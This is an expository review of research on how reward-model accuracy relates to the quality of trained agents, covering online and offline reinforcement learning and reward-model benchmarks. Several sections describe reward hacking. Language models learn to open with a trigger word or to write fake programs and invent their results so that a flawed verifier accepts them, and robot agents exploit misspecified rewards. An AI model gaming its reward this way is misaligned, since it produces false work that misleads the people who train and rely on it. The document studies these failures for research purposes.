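| 0.2 | 1.83 | 17% | 83% | 0.3% |

(Ranking accuracy here covers pairs of one right and one wrong output.)

In this very simple form of reward hacking, the score that the reward model gives each output stays the same throughout training. Its ranking accuracy collapses only because the agent comes to produce mostly flawed outputs, which the reward model misranks. The average score rises at every step, so someone watching only that average would think training was going well.

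In general, as 1/β increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and assigned reward over the agent's current outputs. The agent therefore stops improving and gets worse once its higher-scoring outputs tend to be the worse ones. In the example, this turning point is at a β of about 0.47, where ranking accuracy has fallen to exactly 50%, though the 50% depends on the scores chosen here. A test on the starting agent's outputs measures the covariance at the beginning of training and is weak evidence of its sign later on.

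### Random and systematic errors in the same task

A verifier that marks answers 0 or 1 can't score a wrong answer above a right one; at worst, it scores them the same. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this case by training two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums with several decimal numbers. The verifier's only errors were ones they added. Some were random, and others were systematic, meaning that they depended on a property of the output, such as its wording, that the agent could learn to produce or avoid.

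The verifier's rule never changed, so unfamiliar outputs could not make it less accurate. Any loss had to come from how the agent responded to the errors. The table gives the share of 500 new problems that the agent answered correctly after training.

| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Random: accepts 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: rejects 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
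| Rejects right answers that use a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack this format | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with the word "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output with the word "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little harm in most cases, because an agent can avoid them by writing its answers differently. In one extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Its false negative rate started near 100%, but both agents, Qwen and OLMo, eventually improved. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that caused the language-detection software to misclassify its answers. Rewording would not help an agent if a verifier rejected every answer in some subject.

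Systematic false positives did much more damage. When the verifier accepted near misses, the agents learned to produce near misses, and by about step 50 nearly every wrong answer earned a reward. With almost all rewards equal to 1, the agents had little left to learn from, and their accuracy stalled.

When the trigger word was "Certainly", the agents opened with it and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but when it was "python", they learned to write something that looked like a program and then made up its result.

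#### Which flaws do the damage?

Egashira and colleagues traced the difference to how often the starting agent produces the trigger and to the trigger's conditional advantage. The conditional advantage is the average true reward of the outputs that contain the trigger, after the same group normalisation that GRPO applies to assigned rewards. It is positive if those outputs are right more often than the rest.

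They then trained OLMo with about 60 different three-word triggers, one per run. Four of them show the pattern:

| Trigger | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Triggers with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers, and the true reward levelled off below what clean training achieves. Triggers with a negative one either disappeared or ruined the agent, depending on how common they were at the start. The agent trained on "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. (Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding as damage that follows the product of the two quantities, but these four cases don't line up that way.)

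The trigger's frequency probably matters so much because correct answers and the trigger compete as ways of earning a reward. OLMo got about 16% of the problems right at the start. A trigger that appears in 6% of outputs, most of them wrong, accounts for roughly a quarter of the early rewards, so training mostly reinforces correct arithmetic. A trigger in 13% of outputs accounts for nearly half.

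The harm also depends on how reliably the trick works. When "python" triggered an undeserved reward only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the agents stopped exploiting the word, and training was almost as good as with a perfect verifier. A right answer always earns a reward, so doing the sum correctly earns more than an unreliable trick. If the trick always works, both earn the same reward, and the agent may settle on whichever is easier to learn.

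These results show that labelling accuracy at the start of training is a poor guide to agent accuracy. In one comparison, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, rather than on both. It therefore made strictly fewer errors on any given set of outputs, but the agents trained with it did worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that one-sided errors push the agent to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

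A verifier that harms one agent can also leave another unaffected. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never produced the word "python" during training, so a verifier that ruined the other two agents had no effect on it. The model did worse than the other two with most of the near-miss verifiers, probably because it could already produce near misses easily.

All of these results come from one arithmetic task with planted errors, but the pattern held across three random seeds, other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. Other studies report similar failures with real judges. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which 5 of 10 training runs against a language-model judge collapsed after the agent found a kind of output that the judge wrongly accepted. In another, the agent was rewarded for its reasoning steps, and 43% of the gain in reward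 vanished when the researchers rephrased its answers, which means much of what it had learned was a style of writing.

### Earlier evidence from games and robots

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues observed reward hacking in Atari games. They took reward models from successful training runs, froze them, and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better than the originals in any of the nine games, even though a finished reward model ought to make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose sharply while their game score plummeted.

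The researchers attribute these failures to the reward models' lower accuracy over short stretches of play, because in some games an agent can exploit rewards that arrive slightly too early or too late.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) looked for reward models that pass an ordinary test but still train bad agents. They simulated three robot tasks: reaching a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They generated episodes by mixing random actions into an expert's behaviour, then trained each reward model on 52,326 comparisons between episodes. They tested the models on new episodes of the same kind.

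| Task | Ranking accuracy on the test | Success rate, trained on the learned reward | Success rate, trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the bad agent a higher score than the good one, so poor training of the agent does not explain these failures.

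In the feeding task's training data, the spoon almost always approached the mouth from the front, so moving it backwards usually brought it closer. The reward model learned to reward the backward movement instead of closeness to the mouth, and the agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with success in the training episodes. The agent folded its arm and spun it much faster than anything in those episodes. Here the two causes of failure combine, because the model's scores are unreliable for unfamiliar behaviour and training leads the agent to behaviour that the model scores too highly.

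Higher test accuracy did not reliably mean a better agent. In the reaching task, increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the agent's average true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7, although its success rate rose slightly, from 4% to 10%. In the feeding task, the same increase in data helped a lot. Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching agent, which supports the explanation that the reward model had relied on them.

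Tien and colleagues also measured the EPIC distance between learned rewards and the true reward, both on the reward model's training data and on the agent's behaviour. In one comparison, a larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but further from it on the agent's behaviour (0.707 against 0.598). Uncorrelated rewards have an EPIC distance of 0.707.

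#### Training a fresh agent

A reward model can also look good because it was trained alongside one particular agent. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained reward models alongside an agent whose episodes supplied the comparisons. They then froze each reward model and used it to train a new agent from a random start.

McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of labelling in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. More training between rounds made the original agent better but the fresh agents worse. They tested ten reward models per setting and trained five fresh agents on each. They suspect the fresh agents did worse because a well-trained agent mostly produces good episodes, so the reward model is trained on few comparisons that show how to get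 from bad behaviour to good. A fresh agent needs that information, while the original agent no longer does. But they did not find the same effect in a small grid task.

A reward model can therefore label the current agent's episodes accurately and still be useless for training another agent to do the task. This may not matter to someone who only wants the current agent, but it matters to someone who plans to reuse the reward model with a stronger learning algorithm or a different kind of agent.

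The grid task had two rooms, and the true reward came from staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely visited the outer room, so the reward model's scores there were close to arbitrary and sometimes exceeded the reward for staying inside. Fresh agents trained on a single reward model often did much better than the originals, and almost as often did much worse, earning close to zero reward. When the researchers averaged five separately trained reward models, every fresh agent did at least as well as the original. Averaging reduces errors that differ between the models, but it should do little about an error that all five learned from the same data, such as the confusion in the feeding task.

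### The rise and fall of the true reward

For language models, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, turned this pattern into a formula. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised agents against the smaller ones. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained and the starting policy, then for reinforcement learning

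gain in true reward = d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on things like the reward model's size and the amount of data. The term with b makes the curve turn down eventually.

The curve has a convenient property. Its peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1), and if x is the distance as a multiple of this best distance, then

gain / best possible gain = x × (1 − log x).

An agent that goes half the best distance still gets 85% of the maximum gain. One that goes twice the best distance gets 61%, and one that goes 2.7 times the best distance gets none. Stopping too early therefore loses less of the gain than going too far by the same factor.

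Larger agents performed better overall but gained less from optimisation. Agent size had little effect on the amount of overoptimisation or on the KL divergence at which the true reward peaked.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that train the agent directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. These methods tend to overrate length, but correcting for it did not remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes a new law that includes the amount of preference data. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, the law accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

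All three studies use another model in place of the true reward, so the curves show how far an agent can drift from what that model rewards, and that model may have errors of its own.

### What the remedies do

#### Refreshing the labels

Collecting new labels on the agent's current behaviour addresses both causes. It adds unfamiliar outputs to the reward model's training data and lets annotators mark down the flaws that the agent has begun to exploit. Ibarz and colleagues collected 500 comparisons at the start and another 6,300 during training, and found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the reward model. Performance still dipped at times, especially with noisy labels, because annotators can correct a loophole only after the agent has started to use it.

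Egashira and colleagues tried an analogous remedy, replacing the flawed verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten undid most of the damage in the cases where accuracy had stalled. In the "python" case, training still collapsed at low rates of replacement, and only using the perfect verifier every second step prevented this. The agents mostly kept the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers. The flawed verifier then accepted everything and so provided no training signal, which meant the agents learned only from the perfect verifier.

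Reweighting old labels is cheaper, but the evidence for it is weaker in language models than in the two-dimensional task. Ackermann and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise posts and used a larger reward model as the judge. The trained model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time with standard training and 73.6% with three rounds of their method, averaged over three seeds. However, the method also moves the penalty's reference point, so each round penalises the agent for moving away from its most recent policy instead of the original one. In a single-seed comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The weights were nearly equal because the researchers raised them to the power 0.001 for stability, which reduces a millionfold ratio to about 1.01.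 Much of the gain therefore seems to come from the moving reference point.

#### Penalising distance from the starting policy

A penalty keeps the agent near the outputs on which the reward model was accurate, which is also why it helps in the regret bounds. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty let the agent reach a higher assigned reward at a given distance from the starting policy, but the true reward at that distance did not measurably improve. Such a penalty can keep an agent from going past the point where true reward peaks, without raising that peak.

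Tien and colleagues added a penalty for behaviour that differed from the reward model's training data, and used a second neural network to estimate the difference. The agent learned to exploit that network as well, and its performance fell further.

Ackermann and colleagues found that adjusting the strength of the ordinary penalty improved standard training, but their method still did better. This suggests that the penalty's reference point matters as much as its strength.

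#### Stopping early

Stopping training early has much the same effect as a penalty, because KL divergence grows steadily during reinforcement learning. Ackermann and colleagues stopped two methods that learn directly from comparisons after 100,000 samples, compared with 300,000 for standard reinforcement learning, because longer training made them worse on the summarisation task. Early stopping can't help an agent that has stalled, as with the near-miss verifiers, because there is no earlier and better version to go back to.

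Choosing when to stop training also requires some measurement of the true reward, even if only from a small sample of human judgements, because the assigned reward is still rising when the true reward peaks.

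## How do the two metrics relate when the reward model labels a stored dataset?

When a reward model labels a stored dataset, better labels tend to produce better agents, but agents can also do well when almost every label is wrong. Offline methods keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour, so if that behaviour is good enough, the rewards make little difference to what the agent learns. High agent accuracy is then weak evidence that the reward model is accurate.

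### Labelling once, before training

In the offline procedure described earlier, the reward model labels every recorded step before the agent starts training, which makes labelling accuracy easier to interpret. The set of cases D is the dataset, so checking a random sample of its steps gives an estimate that stays valid throughout training. The agent also can't expose the reward model to unfamiliar steps, because the model scores no new ones during training.

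Fixed labels don't solve the problem of actions missing from the data. Most offline methods estimate each action's value, which is the total reward expected to follow it. The estimate for an unrecorded action is a guess. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will tend to choose actions whose values are overestimated, even if every label is right.

Labelling errors also spread through the value estimates. The value of a step is its own reward plus the discounted value of the next step. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a reward of 1 to one step in a 400-step episode and labels the rest correctly. Its labelling accuracy on that episode is 99.75%, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the error raises the estimated value by 0.61 50 steps earlier and by 0.37 100 steps earlier. The agent may therefore learn to move towards the mislabelled step from many steps away.

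The agent also might not visit the recorded steps as often as they occur in the data. The regret bound depends on errors along the paths of the best policy and the trained agent, and those paths can be a small part of the dataset.

### A direct comparison on a robot arm

Konyushkova and colleagues compared the quality of their reward models with how well the resulting agents performed. The simulated arm had four tasks: putting an object into a box, inserting one object into another, sliding an object, and stacking a banana. The true reward was 1 when the task was solved and 0 otherwise.

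Each recording stopped 20 steps after success, or after 400 steps, so rewarded steps were rare. The researchers first tried to judge the reward models by accuracy and recall, but the imbalance made both unsuitable. A model that rewards every step has perfect recall. They instead used precision, the F-score, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all the thresholds at which a step could count as a success. They computed these on 59 to 101 separately annotated episodes per task.

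Some reward models learned from only a list of successful episodes, between 181 and 371 per task, which did not show when the success occurred. Others learned from the true reward at every step, but for only 16 to 47 successful episodes.

For the box and insertion tasks, Konyushkova and colleagues plotted all three scores against the agents' final performance. The scores correlated with performance, but too loosely to identify the best reward model in advance. Very high scores reliably predicted a good agent, but low scores were not a reliable sign of a bad one, and some low-scoring reward models in the insertion task still trained useful agents. Part of the scatter may be noise, since each reward model trained only three agents.

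The highest scores came from a reward model that learned from the step-by-step annotations and treated every step in the unannotated episodes as a failure. Many of those failure labels were wrong, but agents trained with this model performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward.

A cruder method used no reward model and gave a reward of 1 to every step of the listed successful episodes and 0 to everything else. The list contained only about one in sixteen of the successful episodes, so the rest got a reward of 0, and the listed ones got a reward of 1 even at steps long before they had succeeded. These labels worked well in the box task, but in insertion and sliding they did worse than behavioural cloning, which trains the agent to copy the actions in the successful episodes.

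The learning algorithm mattered as much as the labels. The main experiments used critic-regularised regression (CRR), which copies recorded actions and gives more weight to those with higher estimated value. CRR performed about as well with one of the learned reward models as with the true reward. D4PG, which does not copy recorded actions, failed completely with learned rewards, although it had reached reasonable scores in two tasks with true ones. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that CRR is more robust because the rewards affect only its value estimates, while its choice of actions still relies on imitation.

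### Giving every unlabelled step zero reward

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tested a method that isn't designed to produce accurate labels. The method keeps the true rewards on a small part of the data and gives every other step a reward of zero, or the task's minimum reward. The paper compared this method with a reward model trained on the same labelled part.

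One test used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward quickly without falling. Scores run from about 0 for random behaviour to about 100 for an expert. The unlabelled data was a million steps from a mediocre policy.

| Steps with true rewards | Agent's score, zero labels | Agent's score, learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 from a random policy | 51.9 | 33.4 |
| 20,000 from a random policy | 59.9 | 47.5 |
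| 10,000 from an expert | 64.4 | 51.7 |
| 20,000 from an expert | 99.2 | 96.7 |

Labels of zero did better in every row, though the gap in the last row is smaller than the error margins (3.1 and 3.6 points). Hopper's true reward varies with speed and is almost never exactly the minimum, so nearly all the zeros were wrong.

#### Bias against data

Yu and colleagues explain the result as a trade-off between the bias that wrong labels add and the information that the extra steps give the agent about the effects of its actions. In their guarantee, the loss from bias grows in proportion to the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, while the loss from having too little data grows with the square of that length. Adding unlabelled data is therefore more likely to help when the task is long and there is a lot of such data, even if the rewards are wrong.

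The bias can also be harmless. Suppose a fraction f of the records of a given action in a given state carry the true reward r and the rest carry zero. The average label is then f × r. If f is the same for every state and action, zero labelling multiplies all rewards by the same positive number, so the best policy is unchanged even if labelling accuracy is only 1%.

The bias is harmful when f varies. Suppose a slow route is truly worth 0.6 and a fast one is worth 1. If half of the slow route's records have true labels but only a tenth of the fast route's do, the average labels are 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent will prefer the slow route.

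Zero labels also have an advantage over a learned reward, because they can only be too low. A learned reward is too high in some places, and training steers the agent towards them. In AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot navigates a maze, the agent scored 17.2 with 10,000 labelled expert steps alone. Adding the unlabelled data raised its score to 82.7 with zero labels and 83.1 with true ones. With a learned reward, it scored 0, so an agent that tolerates one kind of wrong label may fail with another.

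#### Same labelling accuracy, different agents

In a second set of Hopper experiments, Yu and colleagues varied the quality of both the labelled and the unlabelled data. Each row below has 10,000 steps with true rewards and a million without.

| Labelled steps | Unlabelled steps | Labelled steps only | With zero labels | With true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | Random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 38.9 |
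| Random | Medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 69.8 |
| Expert | Medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 64.6 |
| Random | Expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 102.8 |
| Medium | Expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 107.5 |

With labels of zero, labelling accuracy is about 1% in every row, but the agent's score ranges from 9.9 to 106.7. The score mostly follows the quality of the unlabelled behaviour. The last two columns show that the wrong labels lowered the score by 29 points in the first row and by less than 1 in the last. In the third row, adding the unlabelled data lowered the score by more than 12 points, but true labels would have lowered it just as much, so the wrong labels did not cause the drop.

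The two metrics can move in opposite directions. Yu and colleagues combined 10,000 labelled random steps with different amounts of unlabelled expert data. As the expert data increased from 10,000 steps to a million, the share of all labels that were right fell from about half to about 1%, while the agent's score rose from 10.0 to 97.0.

A test on doors and drawers gave a similar result. The researchers reused episodes from other tasks, labelled them all zero, and varied how many succeeded at the new task, so more successes meant more episodes were wrongly labelled. The agents' average success rate was 21% when 5% of the reused data was successful, 54% when half of it was, and 57% when 90% was. However, choosing episodes by success also changes what the agent sees in them, so the test does not isolate the effect of the labels.

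Zero labelling clearly fails on some tasks. On a door-closing task, agents succeeded 12% of the time with zero labels and 99% with a learned reward. Giving more weight to the unlabelled steps with high estimated value often helps. In the first row of the table above, it raised the score from 9.9 to 33.2.

### Why wrong rewards can train good agents

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced every reward in a stored dataset with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. They trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. On several standard datasets, agents trained on these rewards did better than the policy that had collected the data, and occasionally better than agents trained on the true reward. In online training, by contrast, labels that favour wrong outputs over right ones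 make an agent worse.

Many offline algorithms are pessimistic: they assume that anything outside the data will turn out badly, to avoid overestimating unrecorded actions. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The worst possible total is −100, and a fully pessimistic algorithm assigns that value to leaving the data. If every recorded step has a reward of −0.5, staying within the data forever is worth −50, so staying is still the better choice even though every label is negative.

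Li and colleagues call this tendency a "survival instinct". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the assigned reward without leaving the recorded situations. If all assigned rewards are zero, every policy that stays within those situations solves this problem equally well. The trained agent is then good under the true reward if all such policies are, which depends on how people collected the data.

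In one small example, an agent has to reach a key on a grid without touching lava. The recorded episodes stop early if the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic algorithm treats an early stop as the worst outcome, so it avoids the lava and goes to the key, where the data never runs out. It found the same solution with all three kinds of wrong reward. Behavioural cloning failed because it copied the bad episodes along with the good ones.

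Hopper data often has the same property. An episode ends when the robot falls, so the longest episodes tend to be the best, and an agent that tries to stay within the data learns not to fall. Expert data has a different advantage, because the only way to stay within it is to act like the expert.

How much wrong rewards harm the agent depends on both the data and the algorithm. In HalfCheetah, where all recorded episodes have the same length, agents trained with wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation. When a dataset mixed many policies, agents could stay within the data in several ways, some of them poor, and they generally needed the true reward to do well. Broad data therefore makes the labels matter more, although it also raises the best result that accurate labels can achieve. The two algorithms with the strongest theoretical guarantees of pessimism were generally robust to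 wrong rewards. Conservative Q-learning, which the zero-label experiments used, almost always failed with wrong rewards on the data for Walker2d, a two-legged walking robot.

When training agents on wrong rewards, the researchers removed the recorded steps that marked the end of an episode in Hopper and Walker2d. If they had kept these steps, the data would have included falls, with no reward after them. Under reversed rewards, falling would then have looked better than continuing to walk and collecting negative rewards. The removal therefore probably helped, and the robustness to reversed rewards in these tasks may depend on it.

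### What agent accuracy can still reveal

These datasets are a poor test of reward learning. If a researcher compares several reward models by training an agent on each model's labels for one of them, all the agents may do well, including those with useless labels. According to Li and colleagues, Shin, Dragan and Brown had already found in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) that agents could do well with random or zero rewards on some standard walking and running datasets.

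Li and colleagues recommend training extra agents on wrong rewards as a control. They also turn the results into a measure of how far the data alone favours good behaviour:

data bias = J* / (J* − J_worst),

where J* is the best achievable true reward and J_worst is the lowest true reward among the agents trained on zero, random and reversed rewards. If J* is 100 and the worst of these agents earns 90, the data bias is 10, and a reward model can add at most 10 points to that agent's score. If the worst agent earns 50, the data bias is 2, and there is much more room for good labels to help.

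In the robot-arm study, behavioural cloning reached only between a third and two-thirds of the score achieved with the true reward, so rewards clearly mattered. But Konyushkova and colleagues do not report control agents trained on constant or random rewards, so some of the good agents that came from low-scoring reward models may have succeeded more because of the recordings than because of the labels.

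An agent's poor performance can be equally uninformative about the reward model. Li and colleagues warn that even the right reward may not produce the right behaviour if the recorded behaviour conflicts with what the user wants. A pessimistic agent avoids behaviour that isn't in the dataset, so relabelling the data can't easily fix the problem.

### Which states are worth labelling?

If labels matter more in some places than in others, a limited annotation budget should go where they matter most. In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) studied this choice for agents that treat all unlabelled rewards as zero. One strategy is to prioritise the states that occur most often in the data, which is roughly how someone would maximise labelling accuracy. This isn't always best. Picking states uniformly at random worked surprisingly well in some tasks, because labels on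 rarely visited states can be very useful.

The researchers defined a label's usefulness as the increase in true reward when the agent trains with that state labelled as well. Finding the best set of 10 states to label out of 30 this way would require training about 30 million agents, one for each possible set. Adding the most useful state one at a time requires only 255, and the result was close to the best set in many cases. The most useful labels guided the agent along the best paths or helped it return to good behaviour after a mistake.

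Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, considered a reward model that learns from the chosen labels and fills in the rest. Their model is deliberately cautious: it subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each predicted reward, so that with high probability it never assigns more than the true reward. This removes the part of the regret bound that comes from overvaluing the trained agent. What remains, under their assumptions, is

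regret ≤ (a term fixed by the dataset) + (2α / (1 − γ)) × √(average of σ²),

where σ is the reward model's uncertainty about a step and α sets the size of the safety margin. The average covers the steps that the best policy would take, weighted by how often it would take them. Suppose those steps make up 1% of the dataset. Halving the uncertainty on them halves the second term for a given α, but barely changes the average uncertainty over the whole dataset. Labels elsewhere help only if the model can generalise from them to the steps that matter.

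Nobody knows the best policy's path in advance, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a method called SURE. SURE trains an agent on the current labels and finds the recorded steps with the highest estimated value. It then requests a label for an unlabelled step that is likely to lead to those high-value steps and whose reward is still uncertain, and repeats the process. The table gives the share of states that needed labels before the agent reached 95% of the score it would get with all the true rewards.

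| Task | SURE | Uncertainty alone | Likely to lead to high value alone | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.20% | 1.96% | 1.46% | 2.25% |
| Large maze | 0.15% | 2.79% | 2.51% | 2.88% |
| HalfCheetah | 0.71% | 2.49% | 4.10% | 7.06% |

In the mazes, choosing labels by uncertainty alone was hardly better than choosing at random. Most of the labels went to places that mattered little to the agent, although reducing uncertainty where it is highest is a natural way to improve a reward model overall. SURE also outperformed random choice with two other offline algorithms.

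The study compares numbers of labels and does not report how accurate the resulting reward models were, so it supports the weighting only indirectly. The HalfCheetah results also suggest that the agent's score came partly from the recordings themselves. The agent reached 80% of the full-label score with labels on only 0.30% of states when SURE chose them and 0.36% when they were chosen at random. Training an agent with every reward set to zero would show how much of that 80% depended on the labels.

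## How well does labelling accuracy predict the agent, and what can be measured instead?

Labelling accuracy can separate bad reward models from good ones, but it is a poor predictor of which good one will train the best agent. In studies of language models, the correlation between ranking accuracy and the trained agent's performance ranges from strongly positive to negative. The correlation depends on which reward models the researchers compare, where they measure accuracy and what they count as the true reward. Measurements on the agent's own outputs are more informative, but none yet predicts agent accuracy reliably.

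### Benchmark scores and trained language models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that scores a typical reward model, with 8 billion parameters, in about 8 minutes. Each of the paper's training runs took two days on 16 graphics processors, several thousand times as much computing.

The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model scores four answers, only one of which is right, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy on those prompts.

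Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They scored each agent by its average over nine tests, on which the original model had scored 54.1. They also used each reward model for best-of-N sampling, which involves no training. In this method, the reward model picked the best of 16 outputs from the original model.

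| Reward models | Benchmark score | Agent after PPO | Best of 16 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the agent's own model family, trained on similar prompts | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three like these, but trained with reversed preferences | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Three built on a different model | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |
| Two trained only on different prompts | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |

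(The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so they are not comparable with each other.)

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on the benchmark, but their agents differ by only 1.2. The best agent of all came from the reward model with the second-lowest score of the nine.

The benchmark predicts agent accuracy better at the low end of its scale. A reward model that scored 22.1, close to guessing, left its agent at 54.2, almost exactly where it had started. When the reward model scored 6.1, far below guessing, the agent's accuracy fell to 38.0.

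The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, rather than Tulu 3 8B, had the highest benchmark scores but trained some of the worst agents. The mismatch was not large, since both models descend from the same pretrained model. These three reward models were also the best at choosing among 16 outputs from the untrained agent, so they were good at judging the outputs it produced before training. That suggests the problem arises when training changes the outputs, although Malik and colleagues did not establish the cause. The gap remained when they weakened the penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

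Best-of-N results are much easier to predict. Their correlation with the benchmark score was 0.87 over 113 reward models. One likely reason is that choosing the best of 16 outputs can make any output at most 16 times as likely as before, which limits how far it can amplify a labelling error, while PPO has no such limit. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found, with a Llama 3 model and an earlier version of the benchmark, that accuracy was related to regret under both methods, but more closely under best-of-N. It also found that reward models with similar accuracy could produce agents with quite different regret.

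Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tried to choose metrics by how closely they tracked the performance of trained agents. They computed 12 metrics in 12 domains, trained language models with a range of reward models, and had members of the public compare the results on a crowdsourcing platform. The resulting benchmark has one part based on human preferences and another on answers that a program can check. When Malik and colleagues ran their 17 reward models on it, the three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct again came at or near the top of both parts, so this benchmark would not have revealed the problems with the agents trained on them either.

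### Why the correlations differ

#### The range of reward models

The scores that Malik and colleagues published give three very different correlations between benchmark score and PPO result, depending on which reward models are included:

| Reward models included | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All 17 | 0.72 |
| The 12 that match the agent's model family and prompts | 0.88 |
| The 9 of these without reversed preferences | −0.26 |

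The 0.88 depends mostly on the reward models that the researchers deliberately spoiled. The nine agents behind the −0.26 are so close together that chance could easily have put them in that order, so the figure doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. People choosing a reward model for real use usually choose among decent ones, so the last row is the most relevant to them.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* tested 13 published reward models, none of them spoiled. The researchers used each one to train four small language models, with three runs per pairing, and used a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The rank correlation between the reward models' ranking accuracy and the increase in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

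The 13 reward models' published scores on RewardBench 2 range from 30.6 to 84.1, but their accuracies on the prompts used for training all lay between 77.8% and 86.4%. The researchers measured these accuracies on 500 pairs, so each has a margin of error of about 3 points, and much of the order among them may be due to chance.

#### The test prompts

Five of the 13 reward models show how much the choice of test set matters. The agent in this table is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and ArmoRM supplied the correct ranking for both tests.

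| Reward model | Accuracy, training prompts | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Increase in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 85.0% | 69.8% | 0.374 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 77.8% | 38.7% | 0.329 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 86.4% | 70.4% | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.0% | 73.9% | 0.268 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 82.8% | 46.7% | 0.220 |

RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest accuracy of the 13 reward models on both tests but trained the second-best agent. Across all 13, the rank correlation with the increase in true reward is about 0.13 for accuracy on the training prompts and −0.24 for accuracy on RewardBench 2. With so few models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.55 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so neither value means much alone. But the researchers found the same drop for all four language models when they moved the test to RewardBench 2, which is stronger evidence that the prompts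 matter.

#### The true reward

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest RewardBench 2 score of the 13 reward models. With ArmoRM as the true reward, its accuracy on the training prompts was 79.6%, the third lowest, and its agent had the second-smallest gain. The researchers also ran an experiment with the Skywork model as the true reward, which would make its own labels perfect by definition. The correlations were similarly weak, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on ArmoRM, though a judgement about any single reward model might.

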